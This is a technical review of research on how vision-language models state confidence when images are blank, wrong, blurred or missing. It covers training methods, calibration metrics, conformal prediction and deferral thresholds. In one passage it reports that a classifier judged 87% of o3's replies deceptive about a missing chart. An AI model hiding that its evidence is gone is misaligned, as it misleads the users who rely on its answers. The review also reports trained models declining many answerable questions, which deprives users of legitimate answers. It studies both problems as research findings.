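If the image always settles the answer, the lowest possible loss with it is zero. When the wording leaves two equally likely answers, the lowest possible loss without the image is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. When the wording makes one answer 95% likely and the other 5%, that loss is only 0.20, so a model that never uses the image can come close to the minimum.

This argument applies only to questions where the image adds little. In the ten collections used in the paper, seeing the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, and near the top of that range, ignoring it would greatly reduce accuracy. The proof also doesn't show that training produces a model that ignores images, as the paper acknowledges.

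The paper's other argument applies to all ten collections. Training data rarely contain a blank image or one that belongs to a different question, so the loss rarely measures how a model responds to them. Two models could have the same training loss even if, when shown a grey rectangle, one gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 and the other gives a single option 0.82.

The paper supposes that a model fills this gap by averaging over the images that usually come with such a question:

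$$p(a\mid q,\varnothing)=\int p(a\mid q,v)\,\hat p(v\mid q)\,dv.$$

If $\hat p$ matched the real distribution of images, this average would be $p(a\mid q)$, the confidence an ideal reasoner would have without the image. The model is overconfident when $\hat p$ is concentrated on one typical image, because it then answers as if it had received that image. In van Buuren's analogy with incomplete surveys, this is like filling in a missing answer once instead of several times. This account of how models work is still a supposition.

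### Adding the missing examples

The paper's remedy, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the part of the model that connects the vision encoder to the language model, so that a question matches its own image better than it matches others. The second pairs each training question with its own image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. The model is trained to answer only when it has the right image, and otherwise to reply that the image is blank or doesn't show what the question is about. The 3,000 training questions give 12,000 examples.

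The researchers trained ten open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters in 15 runs, repeating some models with different random seeds. On 1,000 new questions, the share of invalid images that produced a mirage fell in every run, from 45–88% before training to 3–18% after. Averaged over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share fell from 74% to 0.4% on blank images but only from 38% to 24% on wrong images from the same field, such as another patient's X-ray.

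Training also made the models decline more questions that they could have answered. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined to answer questions about 3% of the valid images before training and 15% after, and the rate after training ranged from 3.5% to 25% across runs that differed only in their seed. One run of InternVL3-8B declined to answer for 44% of the valid images, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%.

To find out which examples mattered, the researchers retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different selections. The middle columns give mirage rates.

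| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Valid images declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Valid and blank | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong image | 22% | 15% | 2% | 26% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0.4% |

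Training only on valid images made mirages almost universal, as expected from the paper's second argument. But part of the increase may come from the model learning to answer briefly, since telling the original model to answer directly without explanation also raised its overall mirage rate from 45% to 90%.

The model trained on valid and blank images learned to recognise blank images rather than missing evidence. It declined to answer whenever the image was blank, but it answered nearly every question when the image was the wrong one for that question.

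The first stage, which matches questions to images, contributed little to the result. By itself it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45% to 73%, and removing it from the full recipe made almost no difference in a test with one seed. The paper proves that a certain contrast between images rules out models that ignore the images, but the first stage uses a different contrast. When the researchers trained a model with the contrast from the proof, its mirage rate stayed near the original level.

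### Blur and obstruction that the training left out

The researchers also blurred or partly covered valid images, which they had not done in training. The table compares the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a version trained on all four kinds of example but without the matching stage. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two shares.

| Image | Original: declined / right / wrong | Trained: declined / right / wrong |
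|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10% / 45% / 45% | 22% / 51% / 27% |
| Mild blur | 9% / 43% / 49% | 27% / 47% / 27% |
| Medium blur | 13% / 36% / 51% | 44% / 36% / 20% |
| Strong blur | 27% / 23% / 49% | 75% / 15% / 10% |
| 75% covered | 26% / 26% / 48% | 76% / 13% / 11% |

The original model was wrong about as often at every level of damage. The trained model gave fewer wrong answers as the picture got worse, because it declined to answer more often. It declined only slightly more under mild blur, which had also barely affected the original model's accuracy. This pattern is good evidence that the training carried over to lost detail in general. The effect was weaker with the matching stage included, and wrong answers fell only from 27% to 20% under strong blur.

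The test used one seed and 500 questions, and it didn't include pictures that look odd but remain readable. It also measured how often the model declined to answer, not how confident it was, and a model could decline more often and still be overconfident in the answers it gives.

### Rewarding a fall in confidence

*Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) trains stated confidence directly, by adding noise to the object a question is about and lowering the target confidence as the noise increases. A model trained this way learns to report how noisy an object looks, which isn't the same as how likely its answer is to be right. For example, light fog barely affected Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy, so lowering its confidence in proportion to the fog would have made it underconfident.

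In a paper for the CVPR 2026 computer-vision conference, Du and colleagues reward the model for being less confident when they add noise to the image. They first tested the model by adding more and more noise to the parts of images that contained the key evidence. Accuracy fell sharply while the model's confidence stayed nearly the same, as in the fog experiment.

Their confidence measure is unusual. At each step of the reply, they take the $k$ most probable tokens and average their negative log-probabilities, then average over the $T$ steps:

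$$C=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p_{t,i}\Bigr).$$

Higher values from the formula mean a sharper distribution, although the paper describes lower values as more certain. With $k=2$, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69. The paper's own example also fits this reading, since it labels 17.3 as high confidence and 15.2 as low.

The measure $C$ depends heavily on the probabilities of tokens that the model would almost never choose. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.99. If the next token's probability is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, $C$ doubles to 4.61, although the model is just as sure of its top choice.

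For training, Du and colleagues made a noisy copy of each of 1,936 images, using another model's attention to decide where to put the noise. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning, sampling several replies and reinforcing those with above-average rewards. Besides rewards for accuracy and format, each reply received

$$R=\alpha\tanh(\beta\,\Delta C)+(2y-1)\,C_{\mathrm{norm}}.$$

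Here $\Delta C$ is the confidence with the clean image minus the confidence with the noisy one, $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $C_{\mathrm{norm}}$ is the rescaled confidence with the clean image. The tanh function flattens out, so increasing an already large difference adds little. If $\beta$ is 1, a difference of 1 gives 76% of the maximum and a difference of 2 gives 96%.

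Neither term rewards the right amount of confidence. The tanh term gives more reward for a larger drop in confidence, even if the noise left the answer readable. The other term favors extreme values. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $(2p-1)\,C_{\mathrm{norm}}$, which is highest at full confidence when $p$ is above 0.5 and at zero confidence when $p$ is below 0.5. A squared penalty, as in the Brier score, would instead be smallest on average when confidence equals $p$.

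Another problem is that the training, as Du and colleagues describe it, encourages higher confidence on clean images more directly than lower confidence on noisy ones. They update the model only on its replies to clean images. Such a reply can't change the confidence of the separate reply to the noisy image, so it can increase $\Delta C$ only if its own confidence is higher.

### What the reward changed

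Du and colleagues tested the trained model on Math-Vision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. They included three kinds of image damage that were absent from training. The table gives the change in $C$ relative to the clean image, and ECE in percent.

| Image | Change in $C$, before → after training | ECE, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | | 64.6 → 62.2 |
| Noise | −0.32 → −1.39 | 66.2 → 63.8 |
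| Occlusion | −0.24 → −1.13 | 66.2 → 65.1 |
| Changed viewpoint | +0.09 → −1.29 | 65.0 → 64.2 |
| Mosaic | +0.11 → −0.86 | 65.4 → 63.1 |

Confidence also fell in all three new conditions, so the model didn't learn only to detect the noise used in training. But it may have become more sensitive to anything unusual about a picture, rather than to missing evidence in particular. Changing the viewpoint lowered $C$ almost as much as noise did, even though it may leave everything needed for the answer visible. The comparison also leaves out accuracy in each condition, so it doesn't show how far confidence should have fallen.

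Calibration hardly improved. ECE fell by 0.8 to 2.4 points and stayed above 60. On clean images, better accuracy could explain the whole improvement. The model scored 23.0% on Math-Vision before this training and 26.4% after. If it was overconfident throughout, and accuracy and ECE were measured on the same questions, its average confidence rose slightly, from about 87.5% to 88.6%.

The paper's headline gain of 8.8% is in accuracy, and most of it comes from parts of the system other than the confidence training. When answering, the full system draws several replies, and Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro plans the steps, criticises the replies and votes on the answer. On Math-Vision, this procedure scored 38.0% without the confidence training and 42.4% with it. The 38.0% is probably too low, because it is identical to the score on open-ended questions alone, and the multiple-choice score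 was 43.0%. Weighting those two scores as in the table's other rows gives about 40.5%, so the confidence training added roughly 2 points to the full system.

### Separate confidence in the picture

A model can give a wrong answer because it misread the picture or because it reasoned badly from a correct reading. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains models to rate their confidence in these two steps separately. The model describes the image, reasons from its description and then rates each step from 0 to 10. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is closer to the lower rating than an ordinary average would be. For example, ratings of 9 and 3 have a harmonic mean of 4.5 and an ordinary average of 6.

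Training the visual rating requires some measure of whether the description is right, and the training data have no such labels. Xiao and colleagues therefore estimate it. They hide 80% of the image in random patches and calculate how much the probabilities of the description's tokens change, using the same divergence as the Visual Sensitivity Index. They combine this divergence $D$ with the average entropy $\mathcal H$ of the tokens when the image is intact:

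$$S=\ln D-\ln\mathcal H.$$

The score is high when the description depends on the image and the model's uncertainty about its words is low. The reward penalizes the squared gap between the visual rating and this score, and the squared gap between overall confidence and whether the answer was right.

The score is relative because Xiao and colleagues rescale it within each batch of examples. A description with an average score gets a target of 0.5 even if every picture in the batch is clear. The estimate still separated correct from incorrect descriptions with an AUROC of 0.746, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge.

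Across 13 benchmarks, training reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen3-VL-4B from 0.421 to 0.098 and of Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.401 to 0.071. (The paper's text gives 0.204 as the 8B model's starting value, but the individual results average 0.401.) Accuracy also rose, from 52% to 73% for the 4B model, and higher accuracy reduces an overconfident model's calibration error even if its confidence stays the same.

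Yang, Han and colleagues tested the trained models on two further collections, MM-Vet and GQA, in their September 2026 preprint *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*. The table gives ECE before and after training, with the source of the training questions in the first row.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL-39K (source of the training questions) | 0.622 → 0.026 | 0.460 → 0.033 |
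| MathVision (competition mathematics) | 0.794 → 0.170 | 0.428 → 0.094 |
| LogicVista (logic puzzles) | 0.315 → 0.203 | 0.308 → 0.109 |
| MMMU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 0.474 → 0.335 | 0.518 → 0.220 |
| A-OKVQA (common sense) | 0.022 → 0.017 | 0.057 → 0.059 |
| MM-Vet (mixed visual tasks) | 0.317 → 0.352 | 0.405 → 0.344 |
| GQA (everyday scenes) | 0.200 → 0.223 | 0.338 → 0.246 |

The improvement was largest on the familiar questions and on mathematics. It transferred well to similar problems but poorly to ordinary questions about pictures. On two sets of such questions, MM-Vet and GQA, the smaller model became slightly worse calibrated, and AUROC barely changed for either model.

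The masked images also account for less of the improvement than the method's design suggests. For the 4B model, splitting confidence in two without the visual score gave an average ECE of 0.164, about the same as training a single confidence. Adding only the masked-image part of the score lowered ECE to 0.124, but adding only the entropy part, which needs no masking, lowered it to 0.119. Using both raised AUROC further, from about 0.72 to 0.75.

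### Removing the image after training

Xiao and colleagues then removed the images from problems in DynaMath, a mathematics benchmark, and compared the 4B model's average confidence.

| Training | With the image | Without the image | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.926 | 0.698 | 0.228 |
| Single confidence (RLCR) | 0.937 | 0.532 | 0.405 |
| Separate visual confidence | 0.834 | 0.218 | 0.616 |

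This result is one of the clearest signs that training can make a model's confidence depend on the evidence. Training used the masked images only to score descriptions of intact ones, so the model was never trained to state its confidence about a damaged or missing image. It therefore can't simply have memorised that masked images should get low confidence.

Confidence also fell more after training with RLCR, which rewards accuracy and calibration without altering any image, than it did in the original model. Some of the benefit therefore comes from ordinary calibration training. Xiao and colleagues do not report accuracy without the images, so it is unclear whether 0.218 is the right level. They also did not test intermediate amounts of damage, and a missing image is easier to detect than a blurred one.

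### Changing what the model wrote

Yang and colleagues doubt that such confidence reflects how the model reached its answer. A model could get a low ECE by learning how often it is right on each kind of problem, without checking its description or reasoning on a given problem.

To test this, they kept the question and image fixed and replaced the model's description of the image, its reasoning or its answer. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the confidence ratings from 0 to 10 before and after each replacement. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. They counted a change as small if the divergence was at most 0.1.

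Changing the visual description made only a small difference to Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence in 64% to 73% of comparisons before calibration training and in 70% to 79% after it, depending on the benchmark. For the 4B model, the share rose from about 40% to between 82% and 90%. Yang and colleagues conclude that confidence is largely independent of what the model wrote, and that calibration training can make this worse.

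However, Yang and colleagues had asked another model for new descriptions that were "consistent with the image" and led to the same answer. Two accurate descriptions of one picture should produce the same confidence, so a small change is often the right response. The original and trained models also aren't measured in quite the same way. The original models state one confidence rating, but the trained models state two, and Yang and colleagues average the changes in them. If the visual rating changed by 0.18 and the reasoning rating didn't change, the average would be 0.09, which would count as small.

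The divergence also doesn't depend on how far apart the ratings are. Moving a little under a fifth of the probability from 9 to another rating gives a divergence of about 0.1, whether the new rating is 8 or 0. But average confidence falls by about 0.02 if the new rating is 8, and by about 0.17 if it is 0.

Yang and colleagues' more informative test inserted one deliberate mistake, such as a wrong colour or number in the description, into each of a set of correct solutions to problems from ten benchmarks. The mistakes lowered the 8B model's confidence by 0.084 before calibration training and by 0.065 after it, averaged over errors in the description, the reasoning and the answer. The drop was smallest for errors in the description. For those errors, they used the trained models' visual rating, which should fall when the description is false. Some of the mistakes were hard to find, though,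 since a separate model identified the faulty description in only 75.5% of the pairs it checked.

Hiding the description and reasoning from the 8B model while it stated its confidence lowered that confidence by 0.079 on average before calibration training and raised it by 0.018 afterward. The model could still see the answer and judge how well the answer fitted the problem. But the trained model's confidence can't depend much on the description, since hiding the description didn't lower it.

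These findings are consistent with the large fall in confidence when Xiao and colleagues removed the images. Yang and colleagues changed the text and kept the picture, so the trained confidence may depend directly on the picture and hardly at all on the written description. That would still be a problem for users, because a high visual rating would be little evidence that the description is accurate, even if a low one could correctly signal that the picture is missing.

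### Matching the fall in accuracy

The methods above reward a drop in confidence or train calibration on intact images. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) instead train the model to lower its confidence by as much as its accuracy falls, as an ideal reasoner would. Their June preprint, *Just how sure are you?*, covers questions about medical images.

They present each question in four versions, combining the original or a completely black image with the original or altered answer options. The altered options keep the right answer but replace the wrong ones with options from similar questions, so that the model can't rely on familiar combinations. The model answers each version ten times, and the share of right answers becomes the target for its stated confidence. For two versions $j$ and $k$ that differ in only one respect, the training also penalises

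$$\bigl[(\hat c_j-\hat c_k)-(\hat a_j-\hat a_k)\bigr]^2,$$

where $\hat c$ is the average stated confidence and $\hat a$ the share of right answers. Suppose a model is right 8 times out of 10 with an X-ray and 3 times with a black image. Its confidence should then fall by 0.5. If it falls only from 0.9 to 0.8, the penalty is $(0.1-0.5)^2$, or 0.16. If the question can be answered from its wording, accuracy doesn't fall and the model isn't rewarded for becoming less confident.

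There are two further terms. One pulls confidence towards 0.5 so that the model doesn't state only extreme values, and the other keeps its answers close to those of the original model. The table gives results for MedGemma-4B before and after training on OmniMedVQA. The other two benchmarks were not used in training.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 0.705 → 0.805 | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.219 → 0.111 | 0.628 → 0.926 |
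| PMC-VQA | 0.455 → 0.463 | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.445 → 0.243 | 0.533 → 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.238 → 0.234 | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.617 → 0.257 | 0.486 → 0.514 |

On the familiar benchmark, the model became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, although its ECE rose slightly. Qwen2-VL-7B also reached a high AUROC of 0.884 on this benchmark.

The large falls in ECE on the new benchmarks are less impressive than they look, because a model that stated 50% confidence on every question would have a Brier score of 0.25, and the trained model scored 0.243 and 0.257. On MedXpertQA, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Much of the gain there may come from lowering excessive confidence towards 50%, which the model could do without using the image.

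These scores don't show how far the trained model's confidence falls on a black image or a blurred scan. The only damaged images in the training are completely black, which could be too narrow a range. In the experiments with TIDE, training with blank images taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline only blank images. Senoglu and colleagues' targets vary from question to question, so a model can't satisfy them by giving every black image the same low number. But it could still learn how often each kind of question can be guessed when the picture is black, without learning to recognise an unreadable scan.

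Not everyone who uses a medical model can retrain it. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun and Ben Abacha (2026) found overconfidence in three families of open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, and neither larger models nor different prompts removed it. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts the model's confidence into a probability of being right, reduced calibration error more than prompting did. It has the same limit as temperature scaling on dark photographs, because it adjusts only the confidence itself. Byun and Ben Abacha also use signals from a detector that checks whether the answer is grounded in the image as input.

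## Confidence thresholds when conditions change

Developers who can't retrain a model can still choose which of its answers to use, usually by setting a confidence threshold. For example, a system might answer when its confidence is at least 0.9 and otherwise defer to a person.

Suppose that on clear inputs, 90% of answers pass this threshold and 1% of those are wrong. On degraded inputs, 50% pass and 55% of those are wrong. These numbers are hypothetical, but the second pair is close to Qwen3-VL-2B's results at the four murkiest levels of fog and water. If a share $d$ of the inputs is degraded, the error rate among accepted answers is

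$$e(d)=\frac{0.009\,(1-d)+0.275\,d}{0.9\,(1-d)+0.5\,d}.$$

The numerator is the share of all inputs that lead to an accepted wrong answer, and the denominator is the share that lead to any accepted answer.

| Degraded inputs | Deferred to a person | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 14% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 18% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 30% | 20.3% |
| 100% | 50% | 55.0% |

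When the share of degraded inputs rises from zero to 20%, the error rate becomes more than seven times as high. The system can't detect this by applying the threshold, because it measures how confident each accepted answer is, not whether it is right. With a threshold of 0.9, the average confidence of accepted answers must stay between 0.9 and 1, however many of them are wrong.

The deferral rate rises from 10% to 18%, but it would rise just as much if the system were working well and 99% of the accepted answers on degraded inputs were right. The people who handle the deferred cases don't see the accepted ones, so they can't tell how many of those answers are right.

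An overall error rate can also look acceptable when part of the system has failed. If confidence were calibrated, at most 10% of answers above 0.9 would be wrong, and the overall rate of 7.6% is within that limit. But degraded inputs account for 88% of the mistakes and only 12% of the accepted answers. Raising the threshold would help only if wrong answers on degraded inputs had lower confidence than right answers on clear ones.

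### Calibration before and after a shift

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues wanted medical systems to pass a case to a doctor when confidence was low. They found that modern image classifiers were too confident for this, and proposed temperature scaling to correct it. Temperature scaling changes the model's confidence but not which answer is the most probable. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%. They assumed that the examples used to choose the temperature came from the same distribution as the later test examples, which was not true of the dark photographs of food.

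In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested how well models' confidence matches their accuracy when the inputs differ from the training data. They damaged photographs in 16 ways, at five strengths each. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of four methods over all the damaged versions of two image collections. The second number in each cell is the ECE that a quarter of the damaged versions exceeded.

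| Method | CIFAR-10, median / upper quartile | ImageNet, median / upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped on average, but its calibration error grew a lot as the damage increased. Dropout switches off random parts of the network and averages the results of many runs. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of separately trained networks, worked best under strong damage. The first five networks gave most of the benefit, but training even five large language models would be very expensive.

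Ovadia and colleagues also came close to testing evidence loss with a model that predicts clicks on advertisements. They replaced some of the facts about each advertisement with random values, which removes information. Calibration was worse with temperature scaling (median ECE 0.113) than with no adjustment (0.097).

In another of their tests, classifiers sorted DNA sequences into ten kinds of bacteria, but the test data also included kinds that the classifiers had never seen. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore have given an error rate more than three times the 10% it seems to allow.

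### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose a developer has 99 labelled questions and wants the set to contain the right answer 90% of the time. For each question, the developer computes a score, such as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The 90th smallest score becomes the cut-off. For a new question, the set contains every option that scores at or below the cut-off.

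The guarantee requires the new question and the 99 old ones to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the 100 questions is equally probable. The score of the new question's right answer is then equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted. It is among the lowest 90 with a probability of 90%, so the right answer is in the set with that probability. In general, if $C(X)$ is the set for input $X$, $Y$ is the right answer and $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of misses,

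$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The model doesn't have to be well calibrated for this guarantee to hold. But if the developer calibrates on clear photographs and the system later receives blank ones, the new questions are no longer exchangeable with the old, so the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the cut-off from the clear photographs is 0.1, so the set includes only options with a probability of at least 0.9. Each set can then contain at most one option. If the model's top answer is right on 25% of the blank images, the sets contain the right answer at most 25% of the time instead of 90%.

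Including degraded images in the calibration data restores the guarantee if they make up the same share of the images the model sees later, but only as an average over all inputs. With 80% clear and 20% degraded images, the prediction sets could contain the right answer for 99% of the clear images and only 54% of the degraded ones, which still averages to 90%.

*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) found a similar gap between kinds of object. The preprint covers CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which match pictures to text labels instead of writing answers. When the pictures changed, for example from photographs to sketches or damaged images, several refinements of the method improved average results but not those for the worst classes. Calibrating each class separately on labelled examples from the new conditions helped those classes,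 but it required many labels and produced large sets, which are less informative to the user.

The guarantee can fail even when the question stays the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), a preprint, studied groups of language models that see each other's answers. The prediction sets contained the right answer 90% of the time under normal conditions, but only 74% of the time when all the other models gave the same wrong answer. On questions where the model had low confidence, the rate fell from 87% to 47%, while the average an operator would monitor was 76%.

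Changes to the software can have the same effect. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight language models in 12 configurations, varying the sampling temperature and how many bits store each parameter. If a developer calibrated in one configuration and deployed in another, the sets could contain the right answer much less often than tests in a single configuration suggested. A company that compresses a model would therefore have to calibrate it again, even if its users send the same questions.

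Some methods try to correct for a known kind of change. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. When the subject changed on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, its sets of possible answers contained the right one more often than the standard method's. But reweighting needs calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. For example, it can't show how a model behaves in fog if none of the calibration examples include fog.

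*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) deals with changes in the mix of several known groups, as in the threshold example. Its method uses a classifier to estimate which group each input belongs to, and the method's guarantee depends on how well calibrated that classifier is. In the paper's language test, both this method and the standard one came close to the target on average, but the standard method's results varied more between test conditions.

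Including the right answer in a set is also different from giving a single right answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proposes a method that either gives one answer or abstains. It aims to control the error rate among the answers it gives, which is the rate that rose from 1% to 7.6% in the example. A limit learned from clear inputs would still give little assurance about degraded ones.

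### Is evidence loss just another kind of difficulty?

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. If language models show it too, their overconfidence on degraded inputs might be one example of a general failure to adjust confidence to difficulty.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 models after publicly registering their plans. Their test, LifeEval, gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the real probability from US government life tables, so they can change the difficulty precisely without changing the type of question.

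When the margin increased from one year to 20 years, the models' average confidence rose 46 points, from 34.2% to 80.5%, while their actual probability of being right rose 82 points, from 9.6% to 92.0%. In the fog experiment, Qwen3-VL-2B's token-probability confidence changed only about a quarter as much as its accuracy, and its stated confidence changed even less.

Models differed widely from the average. Michael and colleagues measured how much each model's overconfidence rises with difficulty. A model that made the best possible guesses but always stated the same confidence would score 1, and one that adjusted its confidence perfectly would score 0. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so it hardly adjusted. GPT-4o scored 0.604, o3 scored 0.189 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. The five models marketed as reasoning models averaged 0.168, compared with 0.732 for the other six. Newer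 models have since replaced most of the eleven.

The results for o3 suggest that losing evidence differs from facing a harder question. In LifeEval, o3 adjusted its confidence well to difficulty, but in OpenAI's test with missing charts, a classifier labelled 87% of its replies deceptive. The tests measure different things, since LifeEval scores stated probabilities and OpenAI's test scores whether a reply is honest about the missing chart. Still, o3's skill at judging difficulty evidently didn't lead it to report that its evidence was gone.

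The difference may be that a LifeEval prompt contains everything needed to judge the difficulty. Guessing an age at death to within one year is obviously hard. But "What is the object inside the red box?" is easy if the photograph is clear and impossible if it is blank, so the model has to judge the photograph as well as the wording.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) points the same way. It added misleading details to problems from a graduate economics exam, and accuracy fell most on problems the models had rated easy in their original form. Accuracy has less room to fall on hard problems, since models often get them wrong anyway. But apart from the very hardest problems, the models' ratings barely tracked their success even before the details were added.

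Michael and colleagues also argue that adding or removing context is a poor way to control difficulty, because nobody knows how much each piece matters. A better comparison would match hard questions on clear images with easy questions on degraded ones, so that a model is right equally often on both. If losing evidence only makes questions harder, the model's average confidence should be the same in both groups.

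### Confidence about a hidden chess piece

Autonomous systems may use a confidence threshold to decide when to act without asking a person. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026), a preprint, reports that only 1 of 62 high-confidence cases was correct in a variant of chess.

In this variant, a player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and the opponent wins by capturing whichever piece has it. On each turn, the model chose a move and gave the probability that each of several enemy pieces was royal. In the 62 cases, the model captured a piece to which it had given a probability of at least 0.5. Only one of those pieces was royal, although a calibrated model would have been right at least half the time.

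The result therefore concerns a threshold of 0.5, not 0.9. It measures beliefs about the hidden piece rather than the quality of the moves, since capturing an ordinary piece can still be a good move. The stated beliefs also didn't seem to guide the captures. In turns where the model had named at least two candidates and captured something, 74% of its captures were of pieces it had not named.

The hidden piece was also nearly impossible to find. No method that Joshi tried reliably did better than treating all the remaining pieces as equally likely, not even a purpose-built tracker with access to the game's internal state. The model's fault was therefore claiming to have a good idea where the piece was, rather than failing to find it. In this respect, the test resembles asking about a grey rectangle.

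The opponent may leave ordinary pieces exposed more often than the royal one, which would make correct captures rarer. An ideal reasoner would allow for this, because it can see the exposed piece before stating a probability.

All 62 cases come from one small model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which another benchmark had ranked as the worst calibrated of 15. The other models did better, but on very few cases. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. Gemini 3 Flash was right in 7 of 24, or 4 of 10 when allowed longer replies. Only the best and worst of these results differ by more than chance could easily explain. The experiment shows that one model could be very confident about something it had no way of knowing, but not how often models in general do this.

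### Checking the input first

A system could check the quality of an input before the model sees it. Software can measure how dark or blurred a photograph is, or check whether a document has all its pages. These checks don't depend on the model's confidence, so they can work even when that confidence doesn't fall in response to a poor input.

Suppose a check in the threshold example catches 80% of the degraded inputs and wrongly rejects 5% of the clear ones. If the remaining inputs pass the threshold at the same rates as before, the error rate among accepted answers falls from 7.6% to 2.5%, but people have to handle 30% of all cases instead of 18%.

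The check must define poor quality as whatever the model can't use, and this depends on the question. A blurred photograph may show a car's colour but not its number plate. A strict check would reject photographs in light fog that the model could still use. The check would also accept a sharp X-ray of the wrong patient, or a complete document that doesn't contain the answer.

To catch those cases, the check must also use the question. The sufficient-context labels for retrieved passages do this, and P(SUFFICIENT) is a similar judgement by the answering model itself. But another model's judgement can also be wrong, so the developer has to test it on degraded inputs too.

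### Testing whether an answer is stable

*CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, ICML 2026) lowers a model's confidence if misleading text easily changes its answer. The method works for questions with a fixed list of possible answers. For each answer the model did not choose, the method repeats the question with a distractor, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives that answer.

Two numbers summarise the $k$ new replies. Instability $\mu$ adds up the confidences of the replies in which the model changed its answer and divides the sum by $k$. The confidence shift $\delta$ is the difference between the original confidence and the average of the new ones. The method combines them into

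$$\lambda=\frac{1-\mu}{\delta+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It then rescales $\lambda$ and converts it into a factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies the original confidence.

Suppose a model's original confidence is 0.95 and there are two distractors. If it keeps its answer both times with a confidence of 0.91, $\lambda$ is 1/0.04, or 25. If it changes its answer once with a confidence of 0.80 and keeps it once with 0.94, $\mu$ is 0.40, $\delta$ is 0.08 and $\lambda$ is 7.5. The less stable answer therefore loses more confidence.

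With one style of distractor, the method cut the average ECE of Llama-3.1-8B's token-probability confidence from 15.2% to 4.4% across seven question sets. It cut Qwen3-8B's from 26.3% to 3.8%, while temperature scaling only reduced it to 24.1%. The method helped much less with the stated confidence of commercial models. GPT-4o mini's average ECE went from 11.9% to between 10.9% and 12.2%, depending on the style of distractor, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's stayed close to 12.7%.

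The formula may be part of the reason. If a model changes its answer both times but states 0.95 every time, $\delta$ is zero and $\lambda$ becomes very large, so the answer counts as far more reliable than the stable one in the example. Identical confidence values are unlikely with exact token probabilities but quite possible when a model states its confidence in round numbers.

CaliDist needs 200 labelled examples for each task and one extra run for each alternative answer, so a question with ten options needs nine more runs. Jawad and Caragea added misleading text but never removed evidence. Without evidence, a model's answer might change easily under misleading text, and the method would then correctly lower its confidence. But the method would miss wrong guesses that stay the same despite the misleading text, just as entropy missed consistent wrong guesses in van Buuren's experiment.

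### Comparing answers with and without the evidence

A third option is to ask each question twice, once with the image or passage and once without it. If the model's confidence in its answer is much higher with the evidence, the evidence has affected the answer. This needs no measure of image quality, but it doubles the number of runs. The table shows three hypothetical cases.

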